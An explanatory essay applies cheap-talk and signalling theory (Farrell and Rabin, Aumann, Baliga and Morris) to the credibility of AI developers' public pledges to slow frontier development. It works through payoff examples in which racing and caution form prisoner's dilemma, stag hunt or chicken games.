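# When costless AI safety pledges can still carry information between rivals

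## What is a costless pledge, and how can it inform anyone?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve the capabilities of their AI models more slowly. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed in public posts the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). What, if anything, did a competing developer learn from those posts about what the companies would do next?

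AI developers and governments often assure their rivals that they will slow down, hold back or put safety first. These pledges are usually cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked by outsiders. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act or statement that informs because an insincere sender would find it too costly. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's account of education, which Sobel (2007) retells in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field. An employer cannot see how able a job applicant is but can see how long she studied. Studying is easier for able people, so a less able applicant finds that the higher wage a degree brings is not worth the effort. The employer can therefore learn something from the degree that the applicant's word alone would not reveal.

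Costless talk does not change anyone's payoff directly, but people respond to it, and their responses do change payoffs. A listener who believes something false will make a mistake, and if the mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a selfish reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this argument in *Cheap Talk*, an introduction to the subject for which they drew on their work as economists. They reject both the view of some colleagues that free words are worthless and the assumption of others that people who can talk will reach the best outcome open to them. Farrell and Rabin think that real people lie less than game theory would predict, but their examples assume a speaker who tells the truth only when it benefits her, so that no result depends on her good character.

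### Types, beliefs and best responses

The simplest models of communication have two players. The sender knows something, and the receiver does not know it but has to act. The sender's private knowledge is her type. For an AI developer, the type might be how badly it wants to race, meaning to push ahead as fast as it can, when the alternative is caution. The receiver starts with a probability for each type, hears a message, and revises those probabilities according to how likely each type was to send it. Sobel gives the rule, which is Bayes' rule from probability theory:

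probability of a type after the message = (prior probability of that type × chance that it sends the message) ÷ (the same product, added up over all types)

Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be the careful type or the racing type. The careful type always pledges caution, and the racing type does so one time in five. After hearing a pledge, the rival should put the chance that the developer is the careful type at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the developer stays silent, the rival can be certain it is the racing type. But that gives the racing type a motive to start pledging too. Once both types always pledge, the chance becomes 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), the same 50% the rival started with. Game theorists call this pooling, where different types send the same message and the rival cannot use it to tell them apart.

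A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what she believes and what she expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing plans alone. For games with private information, Farrell and Rabin use a refined version that also requires beliefs to follow from the senders' behaviour through the rule above. They warn that calling a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium means it would be stable if people fell into it, not that they will.

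### Sally and Rayco

Farrell and Rabin explain when talk works with a story about hiring. A company called Rayco wants to give Sally one of two jobs. The demanding job needs high ability, while the undemanding one suits a person of low ability, since an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her ability, and Rayco thinks high and low equally likely. In their first example Sally's tastes match Rayco's needs:

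| Sally's ability | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This is a payoff matrix, in which each cell represents one outcome. The first number in a cell is the payoff to the player whose situation the rows describe (Sally), and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column (Rayco). Higher numbers are better. In the top left cell, Sally has high ability and gets the demanding job, so she receives 2 and Rayco receives 1. If both players act, the rows list the first player's actions instead of her types, and the rest of the matrix works the same way.

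If Sally says nothing, Rayco compares average payoffs. The demanding job gives Rayco 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. The undemanding job averages 1.5, so Rayco picks it and would switch only if it thought the chance that Sally has high ability was above three in four.

Suppose Sally can tell Rayco her ability, and Rayco believes her. A high-ability Sally then gets 2 by telling the truth, a low-ability Sally gets 1, and either gets 0 by lying. Neither has a reason to lie, so Rayco is right to believe her, and this is an equilibrium. Talking raises Sally's average payoff across her two possible abilities from 0.5 to 1.5, and Rayco's from 1.5 to 2. Sally needs no degree or other proof of her ability.

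The second example changes one number. The demanding job now pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so a low-ability Sally would like that job as well:

| Sally's ability | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco believed whatever Sally said, a low-ability Sally would get 2 by claiming high ability and only 1 by admitting the truth, so she would make the same claim as a high-ability Sally. Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. It would still put the chance that she has high ability at 50%, and it would offer her the undemanding job. A low-ability Sally would get 1, the same as if she had been honest. A high-ability Sally would get 0 instead of 2, because Rayco could not tell her apart from a low-ability Sally making the same claim, and Rayco would be worse off too.

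A costly signal would let an able Sally prove her ability. Suppose a course of study lowers Sally's payoff by 1.5 whatever her ability, and Rayco gives the demanding job to anyone who completes it. An able Sally would take the course, since 2 minus 1.5 is better than 0. A low-ability Sally would not, since 0.5 is worse than the 1 she can have without it. Rayco would learn Sally's ability, but the course would use up most of the able Sally's gain from the job.

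Talk informs the listener when what the speaker wants the listener to believe depends on the truth. In the first example, Sally wants Rayco to think she is able only if she is, while in the second she wants Rayco to think so either way. More generally, Sobel states that costless messages cannot influence the receiver if every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible actions in the same order, because every type will send whichever message brings the action they all prefer. A speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey something by speaking vaguely.

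Under this principle, a rival judges a pledge of caution by the speaker's interests rather than its tone. The rival asks whether a developer that intends to race would be just as pleased to be thought careful. If so, the pledge has the same problem as Sally's claim in the second example. A pledge is also more complicated than her claim, because Sally's ability is fixed when she speaks, whereas a developer can still change its mind about what it will do.

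### Why ignoring everyone is always stable

Talk can fail to inform even when honesty is in the speaker's interest. In the first example, suppose Rayco ignores what Sally says and always offers her the undemanding job. Her words then make no difference, so she may as well choose them without regard to her ability. If she does, Rayco is right to ignore them, and neither can do better by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. Every game of cheap talk has such an equilibrium, because the argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. Sobel notes that it survives even when the two players want exactly the same thing. By this logic, two developers who would both honour their pledges could go on discounting each other's indefinitely.

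In equilibrium, messages also don't need to carry their usual meanings. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally can say "swordfish" if she has high ability and "sauerkraut" if she does not, provided Rayco knows the code. She can even say the opposite of the truth, provided Rayco knows to reverse it.

Farrell and Rabin regard the babbling outcome in the first example as absurd. People who share a language start from a sentence's ordinary meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If Sally says "my ability is high" in that example, Rayco will understand her and, since she would have no reason to say it falsely, believe her. On this view, called the rich-language assumption, talk can fail because listeners don't believe it, but not because they don't understand it. Rayco has good reason to ignore Sally only in the second example.

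The assumption does not always favour disclosure. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for the first, hire her for the second, or make her a well-paid manager who chooses. She gets 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 as manager. If the language had words only for the two tasks, she would have to reveal what she knows, but in English she can also decline to answer. Rayco then makes her manager, because that earns it 3, while picking a task blindly earns it 1.5 on average. Farrell and Rabin conclude that full disclosure is the implausible equilibrium in this case. They reject the idea that talk will always reveal as much as incentives allow, since a speaker may do better by keeping the listener uncertain.

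Farrell and Rabin cite one careful experiment on the assumption, by Barry Sopher and Inigo Zapater, and describe its support as mixed. Formal versions have also run into difficulty. Farrell proposed discarding any equilibrium that a new, literally meant and credible statement would upset, but Sobel says this test is too strict because no equilibrium passes it in the leading models of cheap talk. The assumption therefore rests on how people ordinarily listen, and it is most convincing where the words have a settled meaning. "My ability is high" is fairly clear, but "pace" is less so. Amodei felt the need to explain that pacing does not mean halting model training, only that companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe. Two rivals could both promise that in good faith and mean very different schedules.

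### Which AI statements are costless

Much of what AI companies tell one another in public closely fits the definition of cheap talk. Musk's whole reply to Amodei was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the reply set out no policy, so xAI had made no promise it could break. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post reproduced in Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), but he named no model, date or amount of delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported his call on 30 November 2026 for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. As worded, that call also committed OpenAI to no particular act.

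Altman's September post also made a firmer promise, to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. That promise too was only words when he made it, but outsiders can find out whether the evaluators have arrived, and evaluators who work inside a company can see whether it keeps its other promises. Amodei, who had proposed such access, called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable.

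Unlike a costless pledge, an action such as delaying a model costs a company money and position. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He also said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. How well a delay works as a costly signal depends on what it would have cost a company that meant to race. A rival could reasonably discount the pre-training delay a little, because Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which even a racing company might want to do.

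A promise can also stop being costless if someone detects a breach and punishes it. Sobel's example is a doctor's framed diploma, which patients can take as genuine because the penalties for forging one are large. The second hiring example shows how large a penalty has to be. A low-ability Sally gains 1 by lying, so if Rayco always discovers the lie and can fine her more than 1, she will tell the truth, and what she says becomes informative. If Rayco discovers only half of all lies, the fine has to exceed 2. She will still lie if Rayco never discovers lies, however large the fine, or if it discovers every lie but cannot punish her.

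The penalty for breaking an AI pledge can come from outside the courts. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts a pledge as a costly signal if the government or company that made it would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down. CSET adds that companies may weigh these harms differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. A rival therefore has to estimate both how likely anyone is to notice a broken pledge and how much the company that broke it would mind.

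## Which tests must a promise of caution pass to be credible?

A developer can still change its mind after pledging caution, so its rival has to judge both whether the developer is being honest now and what it will choose later. Farrell and Rabin use an example about dinner to explain how a listener might do this.

Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to eat together. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. Anyone who eats alone gets 0, or −2 at the station. As they leave work, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Farrell and Rabin have Roberto ask himself three questions before he believes her:

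1. If Susan really is going to Eatery 2, would she want me to believe it?
2. If she is going somewhere else, might she still want me to believe it?
3. If she thought I believed it, would she have a reason to go there?

Susan's statement that she is going to Eatery 2 passes all three tests. If it is true, she wants Roberto to believe it, because she gets 3 if he joins her and 0 if he doesn't. If she were secretly going to Eatery 1, she would not want him to believe it, because he would go to the wrong place. And once she thinks he is on his way to Eatery 2, she gets 3 by going there and 0 by going to another good restaurant.

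Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false, which requires a yes to question 1 and a no to question 2. They call it self-committing if being believed would give the speaker a reason to do what she said, which requires a yes to question 3. A promise is self-committing when the promised action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin use a separate term because talk changes the speaker's incentives. Before Susan spoke, she had no reason to prefer Eatery 2 to the other good restaurants.

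They consider a statement that passes both tests highly credible. If it is common knowledge that people believe such statements (everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on), Susan and Roberto always end up with 3 each. If both instead followed local custom and went to the station, which everyone in town thinks of as the place to meet, they would get 1 each.

### A promise that fails both tests

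Susan and Roberto have no conflict over dinner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by letting the other down. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which each partner chooses how hard to work:

| | Roberto makes a high effort | Roberto makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan makes a high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan makes a low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Suppose Susan promises to work hard and asks Roberto to work hard too. Her promise is not self-signaling, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do. His effort raises her payoff from 5 to 7 if she works hard and from 6 to 8 if she does not. Her promise is not self-committing either, because if he believes her and works hard, she gets 8 by slacking but only 7 by working hard.

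The promise would be useless even if Roberto knew it was true, since he too would get 8 by slacking while she worked. Likewise, even a sincere pledge of caution could not stop a race in which each developer gains by racing whatever its rival does.

Farrell and Rabin add two qualifications. Real prisoners might change the payoffs by making a threat that the other believes. And when people play the game for moderate stakes, many seem to want to cooperate as long as the other person does, in which case they are not really playing a prisoner's dilemma.

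### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt lies between these two cases, and economists disagree about what talk can do in it. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or to catch rabbits, which one can do alone:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope catches rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis catches rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

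Both hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets the worst payoff. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so she will hunt stag only if p is at least 7/8. Artemis would like to reassure her by saying, "I plan to hunt stag."

Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing. If Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag, and Artemis will then get 9 by doing the same but only 8 by catching rabbits. The promise is not self-signaling, however, because Artemis would like Calliope to believe it even if Artemis meant to break it. Suppose Artemis has decided to catch rabbits, perhaps because she doubts that Calliope will hunt stag. Artemis gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her all the rabbits, but 7 if Calliope catches rabbits too.

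The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that Artemis's promise conveys nothing about her plans, because she will make it whatever she plans to do. Calliope can infer only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which she already knew from the payoffs. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, sum up the listener's likely reaction as "He would say that anyway." On Aumann's view, even an explicit agreement to hunt stag should leave both hunters as wary as before.

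Farrell and Rabin concede the force of the argument but suspect, without offering proof, that talk will still do a good deal to bring the two hunters to the stag. Farrell had given a reason in an earlier paper, which Charness quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker chooses her action before her message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if she chooses the message first.

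The payoffs show why the order might matter. If Artemis has already settled on rabbits, a lie can only help her. If she has not yet decided and expects Calliope to believe her, her best plan is to promise to hunt stag and then do it, which earns her 9, while deceiving Calliope would earn her 8. An undecided Artemis therefore has reason to lie only if she is not confident that the lie will work. She needs to be at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag before she will hunt it herself, so a modest doubt on either side is enough to ruin the hunt. Charness considers both positions internally consistent, since the outcome depends on what the hunters believe about each other, and laboratory tests have given each side some support.

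Farrell and Rabin find the same defect in an invitation to collude. Suppose two firms dominate a market, each choosing the output that maximises its current profit given what the other produces. One says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin read this as a proposal that each firm produce half a monopolist's output until one cheats, after which both return to their old output. If the firms care enough about future profits, neither will want to cheat while the other keeps to the plan, so the proposal is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because a firm that meant to cheat from the start would also want its competitor to cut output. It would earn more until the competitor found out.

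A developer that did not intend to slow down would still be glad to see its rivals accept a proposal to slow down together.

An invitation to restrict output becomes self-signaling when a firm that means to cheat would rather its competitor declined. This happens if the cheat ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed anything, which Farrell and Rabin think may be the case in practice. Suppose cheating earns a firm an extra 4 while its competitor is still restricting output. If the competitor then returns to its old output, the cheat keeps the 4. If the competitor instead floods the market and costs the cheat 6, the cheat loses 2 overall and would have done better had the competitor declined. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a rival that raced harder after a broken pledge than it had before anyone made one.

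### A speaker who cannot keep the promise

Aumann's argument needs a speaker who does not intend to keep her word, but nothing in the stag hunt forces anyone to be that speaker. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, supply one by giving a player a private cost. Two firms decide whether to invest, for example in new software for dealing with each other. Investment costs a firm either 90 or 110, and brings in 100 only if both firms invest. Each firm also gains or loses an amount x, called a spillover, whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. The spillover might be positive if one firm's investment raises local demand, and negative if one firm's upgrade creates expenses for the other.

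Both firms know that firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1 also knows its own cost, but firm 2 knows only that firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5.

| Firm 1's cost and choice | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 90, invests | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| Cost 90, does not invest | x, −90 | 0, 0 |
| Cost 110, invests | −10 + x, 10 + x | −110, x |
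| Cost 110, does not invest | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

Investing resembles caution in a stag hunt between developers, since each benefits a player if the other side joins in and hurts a player who acts alone. With a cost of 110, firm 1 loses by investing whatever firm 2 does, so it corresponds to a developer that will race no matter what, called a dominant-strategy type here.

If the firms cannot talk, neither invests. At best for firm 2, firm 1 invests whenever its cost is 90. Investing would then change firm 2's expected payoff by (4/5 × 10) − (1/5 × 90) = −10, so firm 2 does not invest, and firm 1 has no reason to invest alone. In four cases out of five, they miss an investment that would have been profitable for both. The spillover x does not affect this calculation because firm 2's choice does not change whether it receives x.

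Suppose firm 1 announces its cost before the firms choose, and the spillover is −1. If its cost is 90 and it says so, both firms invest and firm 1 gets 9. If it claimed a cost of 110 instead, firm 2 would not invest and firm 1 would get 0. If its cost really is 110, firm 1 will not invest whatever firm 2 does. It gets 0 by telling the truth, but would lose 1 if it lied and firm 2 invested. Firm 1 therefore does better by telling the truth at either cost, so firm 2 is right to believe it.

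If the spillover is +1 instead, firm 1 still won't invest when its cost is 110, but it gets 1 if firm 2 invests and 0 if firm 2 doesn't. It will therefore claim that its cost is 90, just as it would if that were true. Firm 2 learns nothing from the claim and still expects to lose 10 by investing, so neither firm invests in any equilibrium. The change raises each firm's payoff from investing together from 9 to 11, but it also prevents them from doing so.

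In a footnote, Baliga and Morris credit V. Bhaskar with pointing out that only the spillover to the high-cost type matters. If firm 2 and a low-cost firm 1 gained from each other's investment but a high-cost firm 1 lost from firm 2's investment, talk would still be informative. So a rival that hears a pledge of caution has to consider whether a developer that is bound to race would gain if others slowed down. If it would, it has a reason to make the same pledge, and careful developers' pledges are no longer credible.

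Despite this result, the firms can still sometimes cooperate when the spillover is positive. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) notes that if the chance of a high cost is below one in ten, there is an equilibrium in which firm 2 invests, and firm 1 also invests if its cost is 90. But firm 2 is then relying on what it believed before firm 1 spoke. With a negative spillover, an honest announcement would work even if firm 2 had thought a high cost very likely.

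### When talk reveals everything, and when it reveals nothing

Baliga and Morris generalise both halves of the example to games in which one player has private information that affects only its own payoffs. Their full-communication result gives conditions under which the informed player can truthfully announce its type and both players then act on the announcement. Each type's prescribed action must be self-committing. It must also be that type's Stackelberg action, the one it would choose if it could bind itself in advance and let the listener respond. Finally, the game must be self-signaling, which they define strictly to mean that whatever the speaker is going to do, it must want the listener to make the best response to that action.

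The Stackelberg condition matters because a speaker can have a reason to understate its willingness to cooperate. Suppose firm 1 loses 11 whenever firm 2 invests. If firm 1's cost is 90, it would still invest if firm 2 did, because losing 1 is better than losing 11, but it would prefer that neither invested, which would give it 0. It will therefore pretend that its cost is 110 so that firm 2 holds back. Similarly, a developer that would match its rival's caution but would prefer a race would understate its willingness to slow down.

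Their no-communication result covers games in which the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker prefers the same one, whatever the speaker itself plans to do. In such a game, talk cannot affect what the listener does in any equilibrium. If one message made the listener more likely to choose the action that every speaker prefers, any speaker sending a different message could do better by switching to that one and keeping its own plan. So every message in use must have the same effect on the listener. If a rival can choose only Race or Caution, and every type of developer gains from the rival's caution, a one-way pledge cannot change what the rival does.

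This result is hard to extend. If the listener has three actions, one message can lead to a gamble between the speaker's best and worst outcomes, and another to the middle outcome for sure. Different types of speaker may then choose different messages, although Baliga and Morris call this kind of communication very fragile. Talk can also work if the two players' private information is related, because different listeners may then draw different conclusions from the same words.

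A third exception is closer to an exchange of pledges, because both sides speak. Baliga and Morris return to the investment game with a spillover of +1, but now each firm has a private cost of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth. Each firm sends a message, A or B, at the same time. In the equilibrium Baliga and Morris describe, firms with a cost of 90 send B and the others send A. If both send B, both invest. If both send A, only those with a cost of 10 invest. If the messages differ, neither invests.

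Everyone still wants the other firm to invest, but they prefer different kinds of chance. After message A, the other firm invests half the time (a two-thirds chance that it also sends A, multiplied by a three-quarters chance that its cost is then 10). After message B, it invests only a third of the time, but when it does, the sender knows the investment is coming.

- A firm with a cost of 110 will never invest and just wants the likeliest spillover, so it sends A.
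- A firm with a cost of 90 dares to invest only if it is at least 90% sure of the other. It would get 0.5 on average by sending A, and gets about 3.7 by sending B.
- A firm with a cost of 10 is willing to invest even at long odds, and gets about 43.8 from A against 30.3 from B.

In the best equilibrium without talk, only firms with a cost of 10 invest. Their average payoff is 40.5, while each of the other two types averages 0.5. Talk therefore helps two of the three types and hurts none, even though every type gains from the other firm's investment. These gains don't require any firm to say "I will invest," truthfully or not.

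### Does a shared language rescue the promise?

Lo tests a version of Farrell and Rabin's rich-language assumption in games like the stag hunt. Under this version, the listener may ignore a message or take it literally, but may not reverse its meaning. Lo then removes any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, and repeats this until no such strategy remains.

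Communication works well when a promise passes both tests. In one of Lo's examples, two people want to spend the evening together, but the speaker prefers the opera and the listener prefers a club. Wherever the speaker plans to go, she wants the listener there too, so she has no reason to name the other place. The listener should therefore take her literally. Knowing this, the speaker says "opera" and they both go. Lo proves that the speaker always gets her Stackelberg payoff, here the evening together at the opera, if every recommendation she could make is self-committing and the game is self-signaling.

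In Lo's investment game, which has a positive spillover, a speaker who invests gets 2 if the listener also invests and −1 otherwise, while a speaker who does not invest gets 1 if the listener invests and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of speaker want the listener to invest, so both say "invest," and the listener cannot tell them apart. An optimistic listener will invest and a pessimistic one will not. The reasoning therefore rules out no combination of actions, and the players may or may not reach the one they both prefer.

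Lo therefore agrees with Aumann that talk can guarantee cooperation only if the promise is self-signaling. Baliga and Morris reach a stronger conclusion for their main example, that cooperation is impossible. Lo attributes the difference to the models' assumptions about the speaker who will not invest. Baliga and Morris fix the probability of meeting her at one in five, whereas Lo lets each player hold any belief about that probability, including a mistaken one.

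A shared language might help more if people reason in fewer steps than these models assume. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, applies level-k thinking, in which each person assumes that others think one step less deeply than they do. In his account of the stag hunt, the least sophisticated speakers expect the listener to choose at random regardless of the message, so they catch rabbits, the safer choice, and say so. More sophisticated speakers expect to be believed, so they promise to hunt stag and keep the promise. Since nobody who plans to catch rabbits claims otherwise, a listener can trust a promise to hunt stag.

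This explains how a promise that is not self-signaling could still work, but it depends on people who intend to catch rabbits seeing no point in lying. That is easier to believe of a student in an experiment than of a company that expects its rivals to study its announcements.

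## What does a shared fear of catastrophe change?

In Farrell and Rabin's joint project, a promise to work hard is useless because each partner gains by slacking whatever the other does. A race to build powerful AI may be different, because if the technology is dangerous enough, a developer that races could ruin itself along with its rival. It might then do better to share the benefits safely than to win the race. The effect a pledge of caution can have then depends on how large the developers think the danger is, and on what each thinks the other believes about it.

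### One danger, four games

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Two developers each choose Race or Caution. Powerful AI is worth a prize of 100, which they share equally if they choose the same action. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. Racing also risks a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, that would destroy the prize and cost each developer 100, whether or not it had raced. The probability of catastrophe is 0 if both are cautious, p1 if one races and p2 if both race. A developer's average payoffs are therefore:

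- 50 if both are cautious
- −100 × p1 if it is cautious and its rival races
- 100 × (1 − p1) − 100 × p1, or 100 − 200 × p1, if it races alone
- 50 × (1 − p2) − 100 × p2, or 50 − 150 × p2, if both race

Suppose a developer expects its rival to be cautious. Racing pays only if 100 − 200 × p1 is more than 50, so p1 has to be below 0.25. For any prize V and loss L, the threshold is V ÷ (2 × (V + L)). If the developer expects its rival to race, racing too pays only if 50 − 150 × p2 is more than −100 × p1. With p1 at 0.2, p2 has to be below about 0.47, and with p1 at 0.3 it has to be below about 0.53. Depending on which of these conditions hold, the developers are in one of four games:

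| p1, p2 | Both cautious | Cautious alone | Racing alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3 | 50 | −20 | 60 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 50 | −30 | 40 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2, 0.5 | 50 | −20 | 60 | −25 | Chicken |
| 0.3, 0.6 | 50 | −30 | 40 | −40 | Caution is dominant |

In the first row, both developers race despite a 30% chance of catastrophe. Racing gives each developer 60 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of −20 if its rival races. Each ends up with 5, but would have got 50 if both had held back.

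In the stag hunt, a lone racer faces a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the prize no longer makes up for that risk. A developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it will race as well, because holding back would only reduce the danger from 40% to 30% and would mean giving up its share of the prize.

Chicken arises when a second racer adds a lot of danger. One racer creates a 20% risk, which is low enough to tempt each developer to race alone, but two create a 50% risk. A developer that is sure its rival will race does better by holding back and losing 20 than by racing and losing 25. In the last row, the danger is high enough with either one or two racers that caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

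The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If each developer lost 200 in a catastrophe, the threshold for racing alone would fall from 25% to about 17%. The prisoner's dilemma in the first row would become a stag hunt, even with the probabilities unchanged.

### What a pledge can do in each game

The results of Farrell and Rabin's two tests differ across the four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the joint project, a pledge of caution is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. In the stag hunt, fear makes the pledge self-committing, because if the rival believes it and holds back, the speaker gets 50 by keeping its word and 40 by breaking it.

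Fear does not make the pledge self-signaling, because a developer that intends to race still wants its rival to hold back. In the stag hunt, it would get 40 against a cautious rival and −10 against a racing one. A racer also does better against a cautious rival in the other three games, by 55 in the prisoner's dilemma, 85 in chicken and 80 where caution is dominant. This is true for any probabilities in the example, as long as a second racer does not make catastrophe less likely (p2 ≥ p1). A racer's gain from its rival's caution is 50 − 200 × p1 + 150 × p2. Under that condition, the gain is at least 50 − 50 × p1, which is above zero unless catastrophe is certain. The gain grows with the danger from a second racer, so a frightened racer has even more reason to reassure its rival than a confident one.

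Aumann's objection therefore still applies in the stag hunt. But fear affects how much reassurance a developer needs. With the payoffs above, a developer will hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. If two racers created a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, it would need to be only one-third sure. A pledge from its rival might make it that confident even if it had serious doubts about the pledge.

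In chicken, a believed pledge backfires. A rival that is sure the speaker will hold back gets 60 by racing and only 50 by also holding back, so it races. The speaker then gets −20. Racing too would bring it −25, so it still has no reason to break the pledge, which makes the pledge self-committing. But whether the speaker means to hold back or race, it would rather the rival doubted the pledge, because it does better if the rival holds back.

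A developer in this position would prefer its rival to believe that it was going to race. But a developer that planned to hold back would want the rival to believe the same thing, so two developers that both made this threat would learn nothing from each other. If neither can predict the other, there is a stable outcome in which each races two times out of three, the chance of catastrophe is about 31%, and each gets an average payoff of about 3. If they instead tossed a coin to decide who races, each would average 20, and the loser would have no reason to break the deal. Talk could help them arrange this, but they would be agreeing that one side races and the other accepts a loss.

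Where caution is dominant, neither developer needs a pledge, provided each knows that the other sees the danger in the same way.

### Why private fear is not enough

Two developers who both fear catastrophe may still race if each mistakes the other for an optimist. Suppose each thinks the probabilities of catastrophe make the game a stag hunt, but expects its rival to see a prisoner's dilemma. A rival who saw it that way would race whatever anyone else did. Each developer therefore expects the other to race, and races too, because its payoff is then −10 instead of the −30 it would get by holding back. Both would have held back if they had known more about each other's beliefs.

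Two developers who both fear catastrophe may still race after one learns that the other is afraid. Suppose developer A learns that developer B is afraid, but B still thinks A is an optimist. B will race, and A will predict this and race too. Now suppose someone privately tells B that A is afraid, without A finding out. A still expects B to race, so A races, and if B realises this, B races too. Each now knows that the other is afraid, but they still race because A does not know that B has learned of A's fear.

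Another private message could correct that mistake but leave a new doubt about whether the message had arrived. These doubts disappear if the fear is common knowledge. Unlike separate private messages, a public event can create common knowledge, because each developer can see that the other saw it too.

Rivals can both hold back without being certain that they share a fear of catastrophe. Suppose each frightened developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is also frightened, and expects it to race otherwise. It cannot be two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back, so it races even if the rival is in fact frightened. At 80%, two frightened developers can safely hold back. More generally, they can do so if each is at least two-thirds sure that the other is frightened, at least two-thirds sure that the other is that sure, and so on.

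Even if their shared fear of catastrophe is common knowledge, two developers may still race if each expects the other to. They are in a stag hunt, where mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and a pledge might help them settle on caution, the better one. But publicly professing fear is not enough to make it common knowledge, because an optimist that plans to race would also want its rival to think it is afraid.

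The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States and China will have reason to speed up until they develop ways of coordinating based on common knowledge of the global risks. Their model cannot test this, because it assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the danger from the start. They suggest that later work study private information and differing perceptions.

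American leaders are currently sending mixed messages about the danger. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, but in September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A Chinese official who feared a catastrophe could reasonably doubt that Washington feared it too, and might expect Washington to have similar doubts about Beijing.

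### Which game is the AI race?

Researchers disagree about which of these games best describes the competition to build advanced AI. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in most or all cognitive work, and the superintelligence that might follow it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute to people who want their own country to race the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters. The argument for this order is that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others, so a country that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy, and one that raced alone could not be threatened again.

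Advocates of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous. Some argue that researchers need advanced systems to study how to make AI do what its designers intend, so slowing down would also slow safety research. In the example above, this amounts to saying that p1 is low and the prize is large.

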